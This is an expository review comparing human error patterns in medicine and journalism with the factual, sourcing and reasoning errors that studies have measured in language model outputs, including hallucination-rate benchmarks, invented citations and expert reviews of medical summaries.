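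Mistakes and slips can both lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose. A doctor who prescribes the usual dose of the blood thinner enoxaparin without allowing for a patient's weak kidneys has made a mistake. A doctor who writes "milligrams" for a drug measured in micrograms, after listing several others in milligrams, has made a slip, and the dose is a thousand times too high. Even smaller numerical errors can be deadly. A pump setting of 68 instead of 6.8 was wrong by only a factor of ten, but it was fatal. A pharmacist has to catch a wrong dose whether it came from a mistake or a slip.

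*Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital* (Bonella, Alves and colleagues, 2023) covers 105 errors reported by 34 junior doctors. Slips were the most common cause, followed by violations. The slips included wrong doses and prescriptions for the wrong patient. One doctor confused nitroglycerin with nitroprusside, which appeared near it in the hospital's alphabetical menu. Slips and violations also accounted for most of the errors that reached patients. In many of the violations, doctors copied the previous day's prescription before examining the patient. The computer deleted the old prescription at 11 a.m.

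We can't tell from interviews why mistakes dominated in Britain and slips in Brazil. The Brazilian doctors also reported errors they had found in colleagues' prescriptions, and a wrong patient or a wrong drug is easier to spot in someone else's work than a poor choice of treatment. Alanazi and colleagues cite research in which junior doctors made prescribing errors twice as often as senior ones, so experience seems to reduce prescribing errors overall.

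Nurses who give medicines mostly carry out other people's decisions. *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital* classified 22 errors described by nurses, 16 of them as slips or lapses. In one case, a busy nurse gave a patient co-codamol, which he had taken until recently, instead of the codeine he was now prescribed. Across these studies, slips seem to make up a larger share of errors when the task leaves less to decide. Rasmussen's levels of performance would predict this pattern, but the samples are small and come from very different hospitals.

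*Chemotherapy prescribing errors*, an audit of 835 cancer prescriptions, gives a better idea of what a complete check finds. It found errors in 167 prescriptions, or 20%. Of these, 110 were incomplete, and 101 of those only failed to state how the patient should receive the drug. Another 47 were incorrect, for instance because the doctor hadn't adjusted the dose after a toxic reaction, and 10 were inappropriate for the patient or the tumor.

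Many of the omissions came from the hospital's standard templates, so the same one recurred. Without the 101 prescriptions that lacked a route, the error rate would be about 8%, and most of the remaining errors would concern the dose or the choice of treatment. The most common error was an easily seen missing detail, while only a reviewer who knew the patient's history could catch the rarer ones. These errors resemble those in a newspaper's correction log much more than the errors in the diagnostic studies do.

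### What changes when researchers sample everyone

Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, show how much the choice of cases matters. They divided 9,147 general medical patients at a Boston hospital into four groups, then reviewed every patient in the group that had moved to intensive care and a random sample from each of the other three. BMJ Group's *Most preventable, underscoring need for new approaches to surveillance, say researchers* gives the number of errors of any kind, which can be compared with the number of harmful ones.

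| Patients | Records reviewed | Any diagnostic error | Harmful diagnostic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to intensive care | 130 | 42% | 28% |
| Died within 90 days | 141 | 24% | 13% |
| Had other complications or uncertainties | 298 | 17% | 8% |
| None of these | 106 | 19% | 6% |

The researchers deliberately included far more of the sickest patients than a random sample would, and 51% of the harmful errors in the records they reviewed caused major or fatal harm. After weighting each group by its true size, they estimated that 7.2% of all patients had a harmful error and 1.1% had a severely harmful one, so only about 15% of harmful errors were severe. The same weighting suggests that about 19% of patients had some diagnostic error, and that around 60% of those errors did no harm. Only about one harmful error in eight happened to a patient who died or went to intensive care, so a study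 of those patients alone would miss most harmful errors.

These estimates are rough because they rest heavily on 20 errors, six of them harmful, among the lowest-risk patients. The reviewers' judgments were also uncertain. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.52, and in the Swiss study it was 0.43. In Boston, agreement between the reviewers' joint verdicts and those of an expert panel was higher, at 0.87, but the panel had read the reviewers' forms.

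Other comparisons show the same pattern. Marx and colleagues found major harm in 10% of patients with an error, while Schiff and colleagues, using the same definition, found it in 28% of the errors that American doctors remembered. In the cases that Graber and colleagues collected, a third of the patients died. Leulseged, Bethencourt and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death in the CHAMPS network*, began with 881 children who had died in seven African and Asian countries. They compared doctors' diagnoses with the causes of death that expert panels had determined, largely from tissue and blood tests. The two disagreed in 39.5% of cases, and 82% of the disagreements were major, meaning that the right diagnosis would or might have improved the child's chances. The tests make this stronger evidence of wrong conclusions than a review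 of notes alone, but the study can't show how often doctors misdiagnose children who recover.

A search method can also miss almost all diagnostic errors. Dalal and colleagues describe a study that searched patients' records at 11 hospitals using a "trigger tool", a list of warning signs. It found nearly 1,000 cases of harm from medical care, only 10 of which were attributed to diagnostic errors. A pilot study, *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events*, found 1 harmful event per 100 admissions with one screening tool and 30 with another.

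### Judging reasoning after the outcome is known

Someone who reviews a death already knows which diagnosis was right. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes a decision seem worse because it ended badly. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) measured both biases in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They asked 191 Dutch doctors to rate the care in four written cases and randomly varied the ending. The table gives the percentage of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

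| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The care in the abdominal case was good by the standard set in an earlier study, but more than half of the doctors who were told that the patient had a bad outcome rated the care inadequate. Doctors who were told also put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among those who weren't told. Knowing the outcome influenced more experienced doctors just as much. In the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, knowing the outcome made no significant difference.

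In the chest-pain case, the care was poor, but the share of doctors who accepted it tripled when the outcome was good. Reviewers may therefore overlook bad reasoning when the patient recovers and exaggerate it when the patient dies.

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested this with an error that was present in both versions of each case. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lungs. If the patient recovered, the error had no consequences. The 62 supervisors gave an average mark of 6.26 out of 10 when the cases ended well and 5.25 when they ended badly, and the Dutch pass mark is 6. Bad endings also drew about 30% more criticisms, nearly all of them about how the trainee had reached the decision. In an earlier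 experiment that van Sassen and colleagues describe, reviewers found twice as many errors in identical reasoning when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

This problem especially affects judgments of premature closure. Once a reviewer knows that the spleen had ruptured, stopping at "muscle pain" looks premature, but doctors routinely stop at a first diagnosis and are often right. To know how dangerous the habit is, researchers would have to count it among correct diagnoses too. Frey and colleagues compared right and wrong answers and found that doctors who were right had spent a median of 250 seconds on test results, compared with 199 seconds for doctors who were wrong. That gives some support to the idea that stopping early causes errors, though the doctors who were right might simply have understood more of what they were reading.

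Researchers have tried to reduce the bias. Marx and colleagues read each record in chronological order to judge each decision by what the doctors knew at the time. *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process* selected patients because they were short of breath, regardless of what happened to them later. The paper argues that the outcome couldn't have swayed its reviewers in most cases, because most of the faulty reasoning they found had harmed nobody. The Dutch experiments suggest that reviewers who see a patient recover may instead be too lenient.

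### Why harm and correction logs give opposite pictures

A review of deaths and a correction log can pick out opposite kinds of error from the same work. Suppose a hospital's doctors make 900 errors of detail and 100 errors of reasoning in a year, so 90% of their errors are of detail. If 1% of the detail errors and 20% of the reasoning errors do serious harm, an inquiry that starts from serious harm will find 9 errors of detail and 20 of reasoning, so 69% of the errors it finds will be of reasoning. If the hospital also publishes corrections for 20% of the detail errors and 2% of the reasoning errors, its log will contain 180 errors of detail and 2 of reasoning, so 99% of the logged errors will be of detail.

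In this example, the log is closer to the true mix of errors. But the inquiry is more useful for preventing harm, because its count reflects both how often each kind of error happens and how often it causes harm. Outcome bias would inflate the count of reasoning errors, but even if half of the 20 were bad luck, the other 10 would still outnumber the errors of detail.

The real ratio is unknown because researchers have mostly studied the two kinds of error separately. Schiff and colleagues excluded reports of only a medication error, and the prescribing studies took the diagnosis as given. De Feijter and colleagues came closest to putting both on a common scale when they sorted a Dutch hospital's errors by source, but the share of errors in diagnosis or assessment varied greatly between sources.

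## Audits of the facts language models state

Many medical studies start from a patient who came to harm and work back to the error. Audits of language models usually start from the text and check every statement, or a random sample, whether or not an error would matter. Error rates can be calculated from these audits because they count correct statements as well as wrong ones. But they mostly check names, dates, places and other facts with a written source, so they provide much more information about errors in details than about errors in reasoning.

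### How a claim-by-claim audit works

The auditor splits a text into short claims, looks each one up in reference material, and counts how many the material supports. For example, "Alexander Pope, who wrote the *Essay on Man*, died in 1744" contains two claims. A large audit covers thousands of claims, so language models often do much of the splitting and looking up.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested 20 models in September and October 2026. They asked each model to list everything it knew about a set of Wikipedia subjects as single facts. A checker model compared a sample of these facts with passages from the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. Across all the models, the passages supported about 49% of the facts, contradicted 7%, and didn't settle the other 44%.

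The true error rate depends heavily on how many of the unsettled facts are false. One unsettled fact was that Derozio Memorial College is in Rajarhat. The passages gave its location only as Kolkata, but Rajarhat is a locality of Kolkata, so the fact may well be right. The error rate would be about 11% if a tenth of the unsettled facts were false, and 29% if half were.

Even the 7% is uncertain, because the checker agreed with human judges only 83% of the time. If it wrongly marked 3 in every 100 true facts as contradicted, about 40% of the contradictions would be false alarms. Wikipedia can also be wrong, as the audits of it showed.

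As in the search for contradictions in Wikipedia, splitting a text into claims can hide bad reasoning. "The council closed the swimming pool in March, so more teenagers were arrested in April" becomes two claims, and both may be true even if the closure had nothing to do with the arrests. An auditor could add the causal link as a third claim, but could rarely check it against a reference work. Splitting also hides misplaced emphasis. A biography that spends four paragraphs on a politician's minor lawsuit and one sentence on ten years as a minister can still get a perfect score.

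Most audits of this kind also don't measure omissions. Giordano and Razniewski did, by taking facts from the reference pages and checking whether the model's list covered them. No model covered more than 35% of these facts. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score but covered 26%, and in a separate test it returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Many of the missing facts probably didn't matter, because the reference material included anything mentioned on about 20 web pages.

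Omissions can matter a lot when someone asks a specific question. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one software test because it was more likely to leave out key facts. An audit that checked only the claims in its answers could have missed the decline.

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) use a broader classification of 11 kinds of error, including omissions and "factual inference errors", such as putting causes and effects in the wrong order. But they had a model plant the errors and chose how many of each kind to include, so their data don't measure how often each kind occurs naturally. The detector they trained did poorly on some kinds, scoring 36 out of 100 for wrongly recalled facts and 27 for inference errors on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false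 alarms. It often classified both kinds as correct, mainly because it lacked the background knowledge to recognize them.

### Which facts models get wrong

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, asked models about 2,000 facts, divided equally between four types, without letting them search. One of the models was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is now well behind the best. It rarely declined to answer. Its error rates in English were:

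| Type of fact | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% |
| Relations involving people and organizations | 31.7% |
| Measurements | 16.5% |
| Places | 12.8% |

These are true error rates, because each is a percentage of the questions of that type. If a third of the questions were in English, each rate is based on about 170 questions and has a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points. Dates were therefore clearly harder than places, but not clearly harder than relations. The question's language mattered about as much as the type of fact. GPT-4o's overall error rate was 22% in English and 44% in the group of languages where it did worst.

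Models may seem especially bad at dates partly because the questions required exact answers. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) asked older models to date events listed on Wikipedia. When the models had to give the exact day and not just the year, GPT-4's score fell by 27% and Llama 3.1's by 75%. People similarly remember the gist of a story and forget the exact figures, although the causes may be quite different. The results suggest that a full date deserves more suspicion from a checker than a year alone.

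Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. In 34% of them, the model had confused related entities, such as those with similar names. In 28%, it had given the wrong date from the right person's life or made a similar substitution, and in 24% it had distorted a value. The other 14% had no obvious source. These shares depend on which questions the researchers asked, and would be different for a text with few dates and many measurements.

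Giordano and Razniewski also rank errors by frequency. The reference pages most often contradicted statements about what kind of thing the subject was or where it was located. Dates of birth and death came next, followed by countries, nationalities and birthplaces, and then the directors and stars of films. In one case, a model gave the cinematographer Robbie Ryan's birth year as 1977, while Wikipedia has 1970. In another, a model described Marie-Françoise Plissart, who is Belgian, as French.

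The ranking doesn't show which kinds of statement are least reliable, because it doesn't include how many of each kind the models made. The instructions required at least one statement about what kind of thing each named subject was, so the models were bound to make many of those. A large number of statements about locations could likewise explain why locations rank near the top here, even though places were GPT-4o's most reliable type of fact. At GPT-4o's error rates, a text with 10 dates and 30 places would contain about 3.4 wrong dates and 3.8 wrong places.

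The same study gives error rates by subject for three of its models. For six of the ten kinds of subject, the table shows the percentage of facts that the reference pages contradicted.

| Subject | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 7.5% | 8.0% | 14.3% |
| People | 5.0% | 9.9% | 20.8% |
| Works of art | 2.7% | 12.3% | 24.4% |
| Events | 3.1% | 5.1% | 13.0% |
| Scientific concepts | 3.0% | 5.9% | 14.1% |
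| Plants | 2.3% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

All three models did fairly badly on people. Works of art had the highest rate for two models but one of the lowest for GPT-5.4, so a list of risky subjects made for one model may not suit another. These models are newer than GPT-4o, but none is among the best available in December 2026.

Errors can also come in groups. In an early run, GPT-5.4 attributed the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, in Cleveland County, Oklahoma. The reference material contradicted the architect, the town and the county. Goff taught in Norman, so the wrong architect may have led to the wrong location.

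An even clearer example comes from a test with 100 subjects that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait and the Dresden U-Bahn. The right response was an empty list. GPT-5.4 produced 213 facts about 22 of the subjects, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 facts about 43. A claim-by-claim audit would count 1,944 errors in DeepSeek's answers, though they came from only 43 false premises. We would expect this if wrong premises produce clusters of errors. Checking whether the subject exists could therefore save a reader from checking dozens of details.

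### How often models guess

The best current models have been tested on AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the set in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without tools.

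The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partially right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. It measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right, so it doesn't measure how often the model's answers are wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. A model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong, and declines to answer the other 81, has a rate of 10%.

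The rates vary widely by model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the percentage of wrong answers can be estimated for some models. In the table, the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1 are partly calculated from their net scores. "Neither" includes partially correct answers.

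| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 24% |

Claude Opus 5.5 has a hallucination rate of 50%, but only about a fifth of the answers it gives are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second for accuracy in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra got about two-thirds of the questions right, it got about 20% of them wrong. The figure for Claude Fable 5.1 also suggests that the range extends above 59%.

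Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score of 46. Out of every 100 questions, Fable answers about 20 more correctly than Argon, but also about 20 more incorrectly. A reader who will look up every answer might prefer Fable, while Argon is safer for someone who can't check anything. Both models probably have lower error rates in ordinary use, because the current version of the test left out questions that had become too easy.

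Differences in guessing also complicate the prediction that models do worse on rare facts. Giordano and Razniewski compared subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. For DeepSeek V3.2, the reference pages supported 37% of the facts it stated about the most obscure subjects and 48% of those about the best known, as predicted. For GPT-5.4, support was higher for the most obscure subjects, at 69%, than for the best known, at 62%. But GPT-5.4 also covered fewer of the reference facts about obscure subjects, 34% compared with 47%. It may have seemed more reliable on them because it left out more facts instead of guessing.

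### Invented references and wrong attributions

A reference can be wrong because the work doesn't exist, because its title, author or date is wrong, or because it doesn't support the claim. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, counted the first two kinds of error. They had two early versions of ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write short papers on 42 topics, and tried to find all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

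The share of references that were invented fell by two-thirds between the two models. The share that cited real works but contained errors stayed at about a fifth, because GPT-4 cited many more real works and so had more chances to make errors. Both models are now very old and worked from memory, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current model that can search. The count also didn't cover whether the cited works supported the claims. *Beyond fabrication* shows that AI research agents still cite sources that don't support their claims. Their papers contained dozens of figures credited to the wrong source.

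*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one case, lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. A precedent is usually a decisive detail because a legal argument may depend on it.

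The count includes only cases that people noticed, so it can't show how often lawyers' AI tools invent precedents. Part of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. Misused real cases are probably underrepresented, because judges and lawyers can find a nonexistent case with a quick search but have to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the argument.

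The count itself may also be unreliable, because the article's headline figure seems to be wrong. Voss gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, but Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11% and another Gemini model, Argon, at 4%. Voss adds that 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. That fits Argon, which answered 48% correctly, so the article probably gives Argon's result as Carbon's.

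The largest study of AI assistants' answers about the news found more problems with sources than with facts. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had significant accuracy problems. Some had both.

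These are error rates per answer, and an answer may contain many claims, so they can't be compared with an error rate per fact. Gemini also raised the overall rate of sourcing problems considerably. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25%. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17%. Bad sourcing may therefore have been mainly a fault of one product in 2025 rather than of AI assistants in general.

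The Irish check found errors in more than half of newspaper items, a higher share than the EBU's 45% for AI answers, but the Irish figure includes minor errors and the EBU's doesn't. The journalists in the EBU study had a stake in the result, since AI assistants compete with broadcasters for audiences and use their reporting. They may have been strict about attribution, just as people quoted in newspapers are strict about their own quotes.

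### How models' errors differ from people's

Models often replace the right answer with another of the same type. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) examined wrong answers to questions about past events. Nearly half of those from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, were plausible and of the right type but named the wrong person or place. Some named the right person's predecessor or successor. These errors resemble the confusion between entities that Shen and colleagues found in GPT-4o, and the wrong prime ministers in the Japanese answers that Iwamoto and colleagues examined.

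People make such substitutions too. One Nikkei article had "Washington State" instead of "Oregon State". The difference is clearer for wrong characters, orders of magnitude and units, which were common in Nikkei's corrections and almost absent from the models' answers.

The difference makes sense, because a model doesn't press the wrong key or pick the wrong character from a list of ones that sound the same. But the models only answered short questions. A model that copies figures from a spreadsheet or converts units might make more human-like errors.

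The form of an error doesn't always reveal its cause. One model gave Mikhail Pashnin's birth date as 11 May 1986, while the reference page had 11 May 1989. In a newspaper, this would look like a typing error, but the model may have mixed up Pashnin with somebody else, or learned the day but not the year.

Plausible substitutions are hard to catch by reading. "1977" looks as reasonable as "1970", and a famous architect is a believable designer for a house, so a reader who doesn't know the answer has to look it up.

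### What search fixes and what it leaves

Besides reducing errors of recall, search should prevent many invented references if the model looks up each work and drops any it can't find. The models couldn't search in any of the tests of fact types or guessing described above, so the error rates in those tests are probably higher than they would be for an assistant that looks things up.

Shen and colleagues built a simple search system to answer trivia questions, and its results give some evidence of which errors remain when a language model can search. It gave the expected answer to 71% of the questions. Of its errors, 42% were on questions that required combining several facts, 31% were on questions for which its sources were out of date, and 27% were on rare subjects that its sources didn't cover. There is no similar breakdown without search, so these shares don't show how search changed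 the mix of errors. The system also used a small, old language model to read the sources. A current model would probably be much better at combining facts, but it would still give an outdated answer if it found only an outdated page.

The EBU and BBC study found that AI models with access to the web still made serious errors in 2025. Some answers were out of date, including one that named Francis as the current pope after his death. Others cited sources that didn't support their claims. Citations help readers check a claim, but they can also make a false claim seem better supported than it is.

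The source may also be wrong. An assistant asked for Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate could take the 4.2% figure from the article by Voss and cite the article correctly. A checker who opened the link would see the same figure and accept it. The checker would find the error only by comparing the figure with the original results from Artificial Analysis. A decisive detail is therefore worth tracing back to whoever first measured or recorded it.

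Search can also retrieve accurate information about the wrong person, as the English ambulance call handler's search did. Every detail in such an answer may match its source, so the reader can catch the error only by checking that the source is about the right person. This is quicker than checking each detail.

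## Expert review of the reasoning in model outputs

A specialist usually has to read a model's whole output to judge whether its conclusions follow from its facts. This is slow and expensive, so studies that use expert review are much smaller than the claim-by-claim audits, and they rarely count the sound inferences along with the bad ones. They still show that the mix of errors depends heavily on the task. The errors in summaries of patient records are mostly wrong or missing facts, while models that attempt original research can do the technical work and still reach conclusions that their evidence doesn't support.

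### Medical exam questions

*Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) examines the questions that OpenAI's o1 got wrong on MedQA, a test in the style of the American medical licensing exam. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and the researchers ran it in January 2025. It missed 63 of the 1,273 questions, but 26 of those were flawed. Fourteen lacked a figure needed for the answer, and the original publishers had since reworded the other 12 to remove an ambiguity. Without the flawed questions, o1's error rate falls from about 5% to 3%.

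Two coders, one of them a physician, then read o1's written reasoning on the other 37 questions and sorted the errors.

| Type of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing the evidence badly | 11 | Stressing a lung cancer patient's asbestos exposure over heavy smoking and weight loss |
| Treatment decisions | 11 | Choosing griseofulvin for a fungal infection when guidelines recommend itraconazole |
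| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | Starting a blood thinner after a brief stroke before doing the necessary scan |
| Ethics and statistics | 6 | Confusing two kinds of statistical bias |

Liu and colleagues treat all 37 as reasoning errors, and their scheme has no category for a misremembered fact. But a model that picks griseofulvin may have misremembered the guideline. If the errors about guidelines and how drugs work were failures of recall, 7 of the 37 would be recall errors. Adding the errors about disease mechanisms and statistical concepts would bring the total to 14, or 38%, so most of the errors would still be in the reasoning.

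One question required o1 to connect an immune deficiency with celiac disease, and celiac disease with a lack of certain vitamins. o1 considered the immune deficiency and recognized that the symptoms in one of the answers pointed to a lack of vitamin E, but it never connected the two. A reviewer who checked each statement separately might have found nothing wrong.

The coders could judge only what o1 wrote, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. The errors also varied between models. Three other models, tested in March 2025, correctly answered between 38% and 49% of the 37 questions o1 got wrong. Weighing evidence badly accounted for 11 of o1's 37 errors but only 3 of DeepSeek-R1's 23.

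### Summaries of patient records

Summarizing requires less inference than answering an exam question, which supplies most of the facts and asks for a conclusion, but it gives the model many more facts to get wrong. MedCity News (2024) reports a study of 50 medical summaries by GPT-4o and 50 by Llama 3. In GPT-4o's summaries, the researchers found 327 inconsistencies about medical events, 114 instances of incorrect reasoning and 3 errors of chronology. In Llama 3's summaries, which were shorter, they found 271, 53 and 1. Errors about events made up 74% of the total for GPT-4o and 83% for Llama 3.

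A summary contains far more facts than conclusions, so these error shares don't show that the facts were less reliable. The factual errors were not all peripheral, since the most common ones concerned symptoms, diagnoses and instructions for taking medicines.

The abstract of *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) seems to contradict this. It says physicians traced 64–72% of the models' remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning and the rest to gaps in knowledge. But the paper's detailed results suggest that the models were better at inference than at handling the facts of a case. Seven annotators with medical training reviewed answers about 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The table gives the hallucination rates for four of the models, all from 2024 or early 2025.

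| Model | Putting events in order | Interpreting lab results | Suggesting a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 18.7% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.25% | 2.25% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0% |
| o1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% |

Part of the contradiction may come from how the researchers label timing errors. The abstract counts them as failures of reasoning, while the detailed results describe ordering events as a task that demands "precise factual recall and temporal integration". A model that moves a finding from a clinic visit to the emergency department gets a detail wrong, but possibly because it misunderstood the sequence of events. If there are many such errors, how they are labelled could determine whether factual or reasoning errors appear more common.

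The table's figure of 22.0% for GPT-4o's hallucination rate in diagnosis is also doubtful. Kim and colleagues write that diagnosis had the lowest hallucination rate for every model, but 22.0% is higher than GPT-4o's rate for lab results. They also call 22.0% "marginally lower" than a figure of 2.25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both statements would make sense if GPT-4o's true rate were 2.2%, so a decimal point may be misplaced. Whether GPT-4o was better at diagnosis than at reading lab results depends on which figure is right.

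The annotators often disagreed as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means they marked exactly the same things, their agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on the risk to the patient. In one case, GPT-4o had to put the history of a patient with bruises, loose teeth and weak legs in chronological order. One annotator objected that it had left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. The other two objected to the timing of visits and findings. A study with only one of these reviewers would have recorded either an omission or a chronology error.

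Severity ratings suggest that false statements in clinical summaries are often dangerous. The software company Respan (2026) quotes a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% from CREOLA, a framework for assessing such summaries. Of the hallucinations, 44% were major, and they were concentrated in the treatment plan section. If the rates are per sentence, a 100-sentence summary would contain one or two hallucinations, and about two summaries in three would contain a major one if these were spread evenly. Only 3% of the inaccuracies that *Nature*'s experts found in encyclopedias were serious. The definitions of severity differ, but a wrong fact in a treatment plan is plainly more likely to do harm than one in an encyclopedia article on Mendeleev.

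### Why omissions are hard to count

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) divides the errors of clinical AI tools into claims that the patient's data don't support and failures to take relevant information into account. It predicts that the second kind will become the bigger obstacle. This is plausible because a model can avoid unsupported claims by sticking to the notes it has found, but it can't take an important note into account if it never found it.

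In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians looked for omissions in AI-written summaries of 25 hospital stays. The OmitEHR program listed ten possible omissions for each summary, and the clinicians checked these against the full notes. Both confirmed 71 of the 250, and at least one confirmed 141. On average, a summary was missing about three things that both clinicians thought it should contain, or nearly six that at least one did.

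The two clinicians also reviewed 250 candidate omissions from a second system, which used a large language model to judge what was missing from the same summaries. Both confirmed only 17 of them. A study that relied on this system would have reported less than a quarter as many agreed omissions as one that relied on the first.

Much of the disagreement was probably about importance. Both clinicians rejected 109 of OmitEHR's candidates, and they gave the same reason for 68. For 59 of these, they judged that the missing information didn't matter enough to include, and for the other 9, that it was already in the summary. Whether information matters enough depends on who will read the summary and why. In one of the cases that Kim and colleagues used, a model failed to report a patient's very high lactate level, which can mean that the body's tissues are short of oxygen. Few doctors would accept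 leaving this out, but many omissions are less clear-cut.

Automated reviewers have even more trouble with omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the best of eight AI judges detected 51% of clinical texts containing a wrong statement but only 8% of omissions. The two tests used different texts, and the judge raised slightly fewer false alarms in the omission test, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. An audit using such a judge could find about six times as many false statements as omissions even if both were equally common.

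Single human reviewers also miss false statements. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared individual medical annotators with expert adjudicators who rechecked disputed passages, and found that the annotators had probably missed many real errors. The same problem appeared in a separate set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young people's mental health. Error rates estimated from a single reading are therefore likely too low.

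### Diagnoses that can be scored

These difficulties mostly disappear when a case has a known answer. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

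The 304 hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians without reference materials got only 22% of them right. In a real hospital, specialists or whole teams would handle such cases. The study included neither, so it can't show whether the system is better than the doctors these patients would see. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients.

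Still, on a task that depends on inference, the system was wrong on 17% of the hard cases and the physicians on 64%. Much of the improvement came from better underlying models, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports. The system got its strongest results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released better models.

This kind of score measures only whether the final diagnosis was right, so a case counts as a success even if the system reached the diagnosis by a bad argument. It also doesn't show whether an error came from missing knowledge, an overlooked finding or premature closure. To find that out, reviewers would have to read the reasoning slowly, as Liu and colleagues did for 37 exam questions.

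### What changes when Lean checks a proof

A written proof can fail because a step doesn't follow, it answers a different question from the one asked, or it relies on a theorem that doesn't exist or that the author has misunderstood. Referees have to check for all three problems and can miss them. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof of the conjecture, but that proof turned out to be fallacious.

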